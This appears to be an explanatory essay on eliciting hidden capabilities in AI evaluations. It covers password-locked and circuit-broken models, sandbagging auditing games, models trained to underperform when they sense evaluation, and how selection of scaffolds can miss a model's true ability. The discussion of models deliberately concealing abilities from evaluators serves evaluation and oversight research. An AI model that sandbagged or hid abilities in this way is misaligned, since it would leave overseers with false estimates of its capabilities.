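*Password-locked models*, a forum post written at Redwood Research, gives two reasons for building such models. One is to test capability evaluations on models that "aren't trying", and the other is to learn how well an organisation could hide what its model can do.

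In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made models with a known hidden ability by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Half the examples paired a plain question with an answer from a much weaker model. The other half put the password before and after the question and gave a strong answer. The resulting model imitates the weak model unless the prompt contains the password. The password doesn't help with the task, so the higher score with the password must come from an ability the model already has.

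The experiments used models password-locked on programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the ability. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a full solution does. Fine-tuning on examples from a mediocre model raised the locked model's score above the mediocre model's, but not to the level the locked model reached with the password.

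When there were no correct examples, Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and learns from the attempts a checker marks correct. This recovered most of the ability on programming and code errors. It worked less well on mathematics, because the weak model that the locked one imitated produced too few correct solutions to learn from. Early elimination has the same difficulty when successes are rare.

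The study provides little evidence about prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make their models resist clever prompts, and they describe the models as poorly suited to testing prompting methods.

### The Elicitation Game and a retest

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. They also built a more resistant kind of locked model by circuit-breaking, which trains the model's internal representations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering failed. On programming, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. They recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

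*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested more methods on both kinds of model. Prefilling means starting the model's answer with words that commit it to answering correctly. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. The paper's own method trains small adjustments to selected attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The table gives accuracy without the password. "Base" and "instruct" are the Mistral model before and after training to follow instructions.

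| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Training selected heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did much worse than prompting on the password-locked models, probably because the paper's main experiments used only four examples. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The recommendation to fine-tune therefore depends on having enough good examples.

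The ranking also changes from model to model. Prefilling and worked examples are about equal on the password-locked base model, so an evaluator might reasonably keep either one, but keeping only the worked examples would lose 34 points on the circuit-broken base model. Prefilling was also among the best ways to extract a fact that a model had learned to conceal in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). But it isn't a safe default either, because it reached only 25% on the circuit-broken instruct model.

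### Fine-tuning as a check on prompting

An evaluator can fine-tune the model on a few correct examples and compare its score with the score from her best prompt. If the fine-tuned model does much better, her prompts may have failed to bring out some of the model's ability.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tried this in a contest between two teams. Sandbagging is concealing an ability during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. The other team had to identify those two, and tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts. One of the locked models, Cedar, gained less from prompting than some models without hidden abilities. There were so many combinations of prompt, model and task that the team also struggled to run enough repetitions to be confident in the results. Racing might have reduced the number of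 runs, but it could not have made any of those prompts work on Cedar.

Fine-tuning on one correct example of a task fully recovered the hidden abilities of both locked models. The team ran out of time to try this on the second model, and the researchers did so only after the contest. Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that one example was enough here because the examples were long transcripts instead of single letters.

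Training sometimes raised the score by more than it should have. The second locked model gained 35 points on hacking tasks from training, although its password added only 13. A model with no hidden ability gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Most models came close to a perfect score at noughts and crosses after one example, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. Taylor and colleagues also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the evaluation itself, so part of these gains may be due to the winner's curse.

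A rise after fine-tuning can therefore mean that the training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a hidden ability and a missing one can start from identical scores, and that both can improve with more data. A hidden ability may need very little data, so a large gain from a few examples suggests that the ability was already there, but the noughts-and-crosses result shows that such a gain isn't proof. The evaluator should at least check the gain on problems that the training examples don't solve.

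The check is also weaker when fine-tuning doesn't beat the best prompt, because that prompt may still be far below what the model can do. In the retest, fine-tuning all the weights reached 28% on a model that scored 58% with worked examples.

### A pool without the right method

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models whose prompt told them to answer incorrectly. Mistral-24B scored 24% on MMLU under this instruction alone, 31% with prefilling and 16% with worked examples. A race among these three options should choose prefilling, which gives the evaluator zero simple regret because it is the best option in the pool. But the same model scored 68% after fine-tuning on four examples, 37 points above the score she would report. Running more tasks would make her more certain of the 31% but would not reveal this gap.

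A pool can also contain the right kind of method in a version that doesn't work. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, revisited the finding that steering fails. Steering usually adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. Le and colleagues instead measured the activations along one direction and set them to the value they have when the model answers honestly. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. On three of the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 94%, 99% and only 44%. It failed on circuit-broken models.

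Early elimination could discard steering for the same reason that steering had failed before. On one model, Le and colleagues moved the activations gradually from the locked value to the honest one. Accuracy stayed at the locked level for roughly the first half of the way, then rose steeply. Steering a third of the way therefore gets the same score as no steering, so a race would drop it without any sign that stronger steering would work.

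For this result, Le and colleagues found the honest values for the password-locked models by giving them the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Niyigaba and colleagues avoided this problem by using the model's prefilled answers in place of honest ones when they chose which heads to change.

### Methods that work only in combination

An agent might need both a command line and a way to keep notes, and do no better with only one of them than with neither.

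| | No notes | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| No command line | 20% | 20% |
| Command line | 20% | 60% |

The interaction is the gain from both together minus the two separate gains, or 40 − 0 − 0 = 40 points. If a third method, retrying after a failure, scores 40% on its own, an evaluator who tests the three methods singly will probably keep that one and drop the other two. Assuming independent results, the command line alone has an 11% chance of matching or beating the retry method after 20 tasks. After 100 tasks the chance is about 0.1%, so testing on more tasks makes it almost certain that the evaluator drops both parts of the 60% combination.

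She can avoid this by treating each combination of methods as a candidate. Three methods that can each be on or off give eight candidates, the same number as in the running example. Ten methods give 1,024, which is too many, but she could test each one alone, then all of them together, then all but one. Testing combinations also measures each method's effect more fairly. If she runs the four cells of the table equally often, the command line appears to add 20 points on average, but there is no gain when she tests it without notes.

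Hofstätter and colleagues report that combining techniques seems to improve elicitation. Niyigaba and colleagues got more mixed results when they combined each prompting method with ablation, which here means switching off selected attention heads. The first row below uses prefilling, and the second uses worked examples.

| Model, on MMLU | Neither | Prompting method | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
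| Mistral-24B | 24% | 31% | 53% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 73% | 65% | 77% |

On Mistral-24B, combining prefilling with ablation beat prefilling alone but scored 16 points lower than ablation alone. On Qwen3-32B, the combination beat both parts, but its gain was much smaller than the sum of their separate gains. Neither result matches the worked example, where each part is useless on its own. But both results show that an evaluator can't predict a combination's score from the scores of its parts, and that a candidate that uses every technique may do worse than a simpler one.

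The same experiments are more directly relevant to the problem of dropping methods too early. With Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, prefilling alone scored 28% and worked examples alone scored 20%, so a first round would favour prefilling. Once ablation was added, worked examples scored 47% and prefilling only 32%. The order of the two prompting methods reversed in four of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, though in one of these the differences were only two or three points. Ablation alone might still beat both combinations, as it did on Mistral-24B. But an evaluator who chose prefilling in the first round and then added ablation would have scored 15 points lower with Llama on MMLU than one who had kept worked examples.

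### Do locked models resemble ordinary ones?

A little more training may easily remove these locks, since researchers created them by training. A model that underperforms for ordinary reasons may have no single cause to find. Greenblatt and colleagues accept much of this objection. A locked model can follow a simple rule about the password, while an ordinary failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. Training with the password may also make the hidden ability easier to elicit. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

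Greenblatt and colleagues reply that too few natural cases are known for a systematic study. They also tested the objection on the toy task by training small models to be locked from the start, rather than locking finished ones. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, but still few. Le and colleagues moved further from the password design by using reinforcement learning to make a model fail whenever its prompt suggested, in varied wording, that it was being evaluated. Their steering method recovered 99% of the resulting performance gap, although it again required examples of the model answering honestly.

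These replies make it less likely that the results depend on one way of building the lock. They don't show that the recovery rates apply to models nobody has locked, and this evidence applies least to scaffolds. For example, the harness limited GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on ARC-AGI-3 without any lock in the model. Greenblatt and colleagues say that fine-tuning can't estimate what a model would gain from tools or a scaffold, so an evaluator who uses it to check prompts still has to test scaffolds directly.

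## What evaluators report and what their guidance asks

Guidance for evaluators now covers how to improve prompts and scaffolds, how to divide the tasks and what records to keep, but it contains very little on when an evaluator may drop a candidate.

### METR's guidelines

METR's 2024 example guidelines for elicitation come closest to providing a selection rule. Under them, an evaluator with several versions of a scaffold should use the one that performs best. She can run them all and pick the top scorer, or run only some and explain why she expects those to do best, for example because they led on a relevant benchmark. The guidelines set no number of runs or error rate for this choice. Running only some versions is a form of elimination, and a lead on another benchmark can be weak grounds for it. Even within one benchmark, GAIA, results on the easier questions gave almost no indication of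 which scaffold was best for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder ones.

The guidelines are more helpful on what to do about failures. METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with the model's ability and a small repair would fix it on nearly any task, such as a bug that cuts off part of the instructions or a refusal on ethical grounds. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Some changes are tradeoffs that help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, having an agent check every step for mistakes reduces errors but may make it run out of tokens.

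The evaluator first addresses failures on a set of development tasks. She can stop once she has addressed every major type of failure, or the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing. On the test tasks, she still fixes spurious failures or counts those runs as successes, but she leaves real failures as they are.

A race uses only the scores, so it treats all these failures alike. If a scaffold fails eight of its first ten tasks because it truncates long instructions, a race will probably drop it, although a one-line repair might make it the winner. An evaluator can avoid this by reading the failed runs before each cut. But a repaired scaffold is in effect a new candidate, and its earlier results no longer apply, so she should rerun it on the same tasks before comparing it with the others. She also has to check every candidate for bugs before dropping it, or the race will favour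 the scaffolds she happened to debug.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation with this method or tested whether the types of failure are as distinct as they seem. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Guidance from government bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute justifies putting effort into elicitation by citing research suggesting that it can improve a model's performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. In its protocol, the institute asks researchers to establish a baseline, decide on the type of analysis and run a pilot study. Researchers share both negative and positive results with colleagues so that nobody repeats a failed experiment. The institute considers the norms for more intuitive parts of the work, such as designing a good prompt, to be still evolving.

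Besides finding bugs, a pilot study could help evaluators plan a race. Ten or twenty tasks give only rough estimates of the gaps between candidates and of how strongly their results correlate, but they would at least show whether successes are so rare that equal allocation is better than racing.

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of a guide called AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. The draft is by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four principles for designing an evaluation: comparability, external validity, cost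 control and performance optimisation, NIST's term for elicitation. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to trade the last two against each other, and racing is one way to do so.

The Princeton researchers want to add reliability as a fifth principle. They ran every task five times and argue that repetition should be a basic requirement, because one agent may fail the same tasks every time while another with the same average fails different tasks each time. With one run per task, an evaluator choosing between scaffolds can't tell whether the lower-scoring one can't do certain tasks or was unlucky on them.

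The most detailed advice on dividing up tasks comes from *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide still cites and builds on the first public draft of AI 800-2. NIST (2026) describes a December 2025 meeting at which Network members and companies reached a preliminary consensus that reflected much of NIST's work. Agreement between the guide and AI 800-2 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent documents.

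The Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 tasks, for trying things out by hand and reading what the model does
- a tuning set of 70% to 80% of the tasks, for choosing among prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of 20% to 30%, which the evaluator uses only for the final score and doesn't look at before then.

It describes using the same data for tuning and reporting as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. A footnote adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more.

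Evaluators should also record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final one. For each change to a prompt or setting, they should record the reason and the effect on the results. This record is meant to let others judge whether the final set-up was a fair test of the model. It would be close to the history of a race, but the guide sets no minimum number of runs before an evaluator may discard a setting.

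It also leaves open whether versions of evaluations that use less compute count as good practice. Evaluators can use racing before that question is settled. If they race scaffolds on the tuning set and then run the winner on the whole evaluation set, the final score comes from a full evaluation, and racing reduces only the compute used to choose the scaffold.

The guide formally excludes agent evaluations, although the Network notes that many of its practices apply to them. It refers readers to other documents, including an example protocol by METR, for matters such as scaffold design. Early elimination could save the most money in choosing among scaffolds, because agent runs are long, but the guide was written mainly for question-and-answer evaluations.

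### The three-way split on 100 tasks

In the running example, the evaluator could use 3 of her 100 tasks for exploration, 75 for tuning and 22 for the final score. The exploratory runs are useful for finding scaffolds that malfunction, but their scores are almost no evidence of a scaffold's success rate. The scaffold with a 60% success rate fails all three tasks 6% of the time, and one with a 5% success rate does so 86% of the time. An evaluator who drops a scaffold for failing the exploratory tasks is eliminating it on less evidence than any of the racing procedures would use.

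The main weakness is the final score, which is imprecise because it rests on only 22 tasks. If the chosen scaffold passes about half of them, the standard error is √(0.25/22), or 10.7 points, and the 95% interval is about ±21 points. Even if the evaluator has correctly chosen the scaffold with a true pass rate of 60%, it has a 12% chance of passing fewer than half of the final tasks.

She could hold out more tasks, but she would then choose among the scaffolds less reliably. The table is based on the assumptions that results are independent and that she tests every scaffold on the whole tuning set and breaks ties at random.

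| Tuning tasks | Held-out tasks | Chance that the 50% scaffold beats the 60% one | Chance that a given 40% scaffold beats the 60% one | 95% interval near a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 22 | 11% | 0.6% | ±21 points |
| 50 | 47 | 16% | 2% | ±14 points |
| 25 | 72 | 24% | 7% | ±12 points |

An equal division looks reasonable here. Moving 25 tasks from tuning to the final score narrows the interval by a third and makes the wrong choice only moderately more likely. Moving another 25 narrows it by only two points, and with six of the 40% scaffolds in the pool, a 7% chance of error for each adds up. For an interval of ±10 points, she would need 96 held-out tasks, nearly the whole benchmark. The percentages work much better on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, where an evaluation set of 200 to 300 gives an interval of ±6 or ±7 points.

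Evaluators can use the runs saved by early elimination to recover some of the missing precision. Testing all eight scaffolds on 75 tuning tasks takes 600 runs, while sequential halving takes 240 and needs only 70 of those tasks. With 66 of the 360 runs saved, the evaluator could run the winner three more times on each of the 22 held-out tasks. If half of the variance in the scores comes from differences between tasks and half from randomness between runs, four runs per task would narrow the interval from ±21 to about ±17 points. If the scaffold always passes or always fails each task, the extra runs would not narrow the interval.

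### Project Naptime

In 2024, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, tested GPT-4 Turbo with a new scaffold called Naptime, which gave the model tools such as a debugger and a code browser. The model's score on one category of software flaws rose from 5% to 71%. The 71% was for a single attempt per task, and the score reached 100% with several. GPT-4 Turbo is long obsolete, but the case still shows how badly a published score can understate a model's ability.

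However, the Naptime result is evidence about the pool, not about early elimination. The original evaluation never tested a scaffold like Naptime, so it could not have dropped one after a few unlucky tasks. The error is therefore part of the shortfall M − μ₁, which was at least 66 points, and the simple regret may well have been zero.

If Naptime had been in the pool, early elimination would have carried little risk of dropping it. If results are independent, a scaffold with a 5% success rate has about a 0.03% chance of matching or beating one with a 71% success rate over ten tasks. A race would have found the better scaffold quickly and left most of the budget for developing others.

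The increase from 71% to 100% comes from extra attempts, which change the test conditions rather than the scaffold. Like joint coverage, the increase matters only to an attacker who can recognise a success.

### How often papers describe their set-up

Readers can't judge how an evaluator chose a scaffold without knowing the final set-up, which many academic papers leave out. The September 2026 version of *Frontier Lag* covers 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Full texts were available for about a quarter of them, and only 18.4% of these stated when the tests took place. Among 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. In abstracts, the figure was 2.2%.

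A smaller audit by Ko and colleagues, which *Frontier Lag* cites, examined 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of these, 96.9% named the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt, 15.1% reported on randomness in the model's answers, and 6.3% reported on whether the model could search the web. Authors seem to report the details that are easy to look up and omit those needed to repeat the test.

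These figures measure disclosure, so they can't show how much elicitation was done. A paper that never mentions a reasoning mode may have used it throughout. The audit also relies on a language model to read the papers, and the model will have made some mistakes. Most of the papers don't concern dangerous capabilities, so developers and government institutes may report their set-ups more fully. However, developers seem to be getting less transparent in general. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases, although the index covers much more than elicitation.

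Some evaluators publish comparisons even when they find no clear improvement. METR, for example, tested Claude Code and Codex against its own scaffolds and found that the two specialised scaffolds gave no clear advantage. Other evaluators can learn from such reports which candidates they can probably leave out of the next pool, and how much testing supports that advice.

### How much elicitation is enough

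Evaluators disagree about how hard to try before concluding that a model lacks an ability. They could match the effort of a plausible attacker, exceed it, or make a moderate effort and add a safety margin to the score. Each standard implies a different acceptable rate of false elimination.

The argument for matching is that safety decisions should reflect realistic threats. The AI Security Institute points out that attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to compute. A score that only a large laboratory could reach may be irrelevant to the risk from lone amateurs. An attacker also has a limited budget for choosing a scaffold and will sometimes drop the best one. In the running example, an attacker who uses sequential halving with 240 runs finds the 60% scaffold about 70% of the time. An evaluator who wants to reproduce that search should accept the same risk,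 roughly 30%, of losing the scaffold, because the attacker's mistakes are part of what the evaluator is trying to measure.

This reasoning fails when there is more than one attacker. If three attackers search independently, the chance that at least one finds the best scaffold is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. If that attacker publishes it, the others have it too. An evaluator who matches the effort of a typical attacker will therefore underestimate what the most successful one can do. Her single search also has a 30% chance of missing the best scaffold, even if an attacker finds it.

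METR's guidelines lean towards exceeding the attacker's effort. They recommend as much elicitation as possible, partly because the users of a widely available model may try many different approaches. To see what this requires, suppose the evaluator wants at most a 5% chance that an attacker finds the best scaffold and she doesn't. If a single attacker finds it 70% of the time, independently of her search, she can afford to miss it with probability q, where

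0.7 · q ≤ 0.05,

so q is at most about 7%. If there are so many attackers that one of them is nearly certain to find it, q has to be 5% or less.

Even exhaustive testing may not meet this standard. On 75 tuning tasks, it ranks the scaffold with a true success rate of 50% above the one with 60% in 11% of cases if their results are independent, and in about 3% if their results have a correlation of 0.6. An evaluator who wants to meet the standard therefore needs to compare scaffolds on the same tasks, and may have to find more tasks before eliminating any scaffold early.

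The third approach is to correct for the evaluator's expected shortfall. METR aims to estimate what a model could do with moderate further effort, but does not require the evaluator to make all of that effort. Instead, she adds a margin to the measured score and states that she believes it is sufficient. A false elimination is then harmless as long as the simple regret does not exceed the margin.

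Suppose a developer requires safeguards if a model can solve 55% of the tasks. The best scaffold solves 60%, so the safeguards are necessary. Leaving aside measurement noise, an evaluator who uses no margin gets this wrong if she picks any other scaffold. If she adds a margin of 10 points to the score, she gets it right with the 50% scaffold, since 50 + 10 is above 55, and wrong only with one of the 40% scaffolds. She can therefore tolerate often picking the second-best scaffold, but must rarely pick a much worse one. Early elimination suits this need because it seldom drops the best candidate in favour of a far worse one, provided that successes are common and the runs are long enough.

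The same margin has to cover everything else that could make the score too low. An interval of ±21 points on the held-out tasks already extends about twice as far as a 10-point margin, and Naptime would have required a margin of at least 66 points. Margins in percentage points also work badly near zero. In the rare-success pool, losing the one working scaffold lowers the score by only five points but reverses the conclusion. When evaluators want to know whether a model can do something at all, they should set a limit on the chance of losing a rare success, whatever margin they add.

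METR suggests two retrospective checks: asking another team to try to improve on the evaluator's result, and comparing projected performance with what agents later achieve. After a number of evaluations, the size of these improvements would indicate how large a margin is usually needed, which could replace some of the guesswork. METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model.

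The disagreement is partly about different risks. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes between bounding what a human adversary could achieve with a model and bounding what the model might do if inputs in normal use unlock dangerous behaviour. Matching an attacker's effort makes sense only in the first case. In the second, there is no attacker, so an attacker's limited budget cannot justify a 30% risk of missing the best method.

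For an upper bound on misuse, it seems most defensible to combine careful selection with a safety margin. The evaluator can reduce false elimination by doing more runs, so she should try to select better than the attackers she has in mind. She should reserve the margin for methods nobody has invented yet, because she can't test them and the error they introduce is larger and less predictable than selection error. If the margin also has to cover careless selection, less of it is left for those methods.

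### What a reader needs to judge the selection

Several standards already call for developers to describe their elicitation. Righetti (2025) presents STREAM, a reporting standard developed in consultation with 23 experts. It begins with chemical and biological benchmarks and is meant to let outsiders tell whether a model report has enough detail to assess an evaluation. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist for academic papers. A forum post, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, recommends that laboratories publish details of their fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting, or at least demonstrate that their elicitation is good.

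Readers need the history of the search, as well as a description of the winning scaffold, to judge how the evaluator chose it.

| What to disclose | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|
| Every candidate in the pool, with its version and origin | Whether obvious methods were missing |
| The number of tasks each candidate ran, and its result on each one | How easily bad luck could have removed the best candidate |
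| The elimination rule, and whether the evaluator fixed it in advance | Whether the rule's stated error rate applies |
| The run length during selection and in the final test | Whether short runs favoured the wrong scaffold |
| Repairs to scaffolds, and runs left out of the scores | Whether some candidates got more help than others |
| Which tasks were for choosing and which for the final score | Whether the winner's curse inflates the score |

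For example, a report might state that the evaluator compared eight scaffolds and used the best one. That would be true whether she tested each on 75 tasks or dropped seven after three tasks. If the report adds that she dropped four scaffolds after ten tasks, and that the best of those four and the worst of those she kept had each passed five, the reader knows that a tie-break decided which scaffolds she kept. Results for each task are better still, because they allow a paired comparison.

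Fixing the elimination rule in advance requires no extra testing. The Network describes preregistration, in which researchers agree on their approach before collecting data, as best practice for AI evaluations. The plan could specify the minimum number of tasks before a cut, how many candidates to drop at each cut, and how to handle ties. Without such a plan, an evaluator can stop testing a scaffold whenever its results look bad enough, and readers cannot calculate how often that would eliminate the best one.

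The most informative addition would be to retest a dropped candidate. After halving with 240 runs, the four scaffolds eliminated at the first cut have been run on only 10 of the 75 tuning tasks. The evaluator can run the strongest of them on the remaining 65 without using the held-out set. If it does about as well as the winner, her first cut was too early and she can reopen the race. One such check proves little, but an organisation that did it in every evaluation and published the results would gradually learn how often its procedure drops a candidate it should have kept.

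Some of this information could help an attacker, particularly the text of a scaffold that makes a model better at designing weapons or breaking into computers. For dangerous tasks and methods, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests publishing a small part and offering more to governments, auditors and other laboratories. An evaluator could divide a selection record in the same way. The number of candidates, the runs each received and their scores reveal little about how any scaffold works, so the evaluator can usually publish those figures under neutral labels and show the scaffolds only to an auditor.
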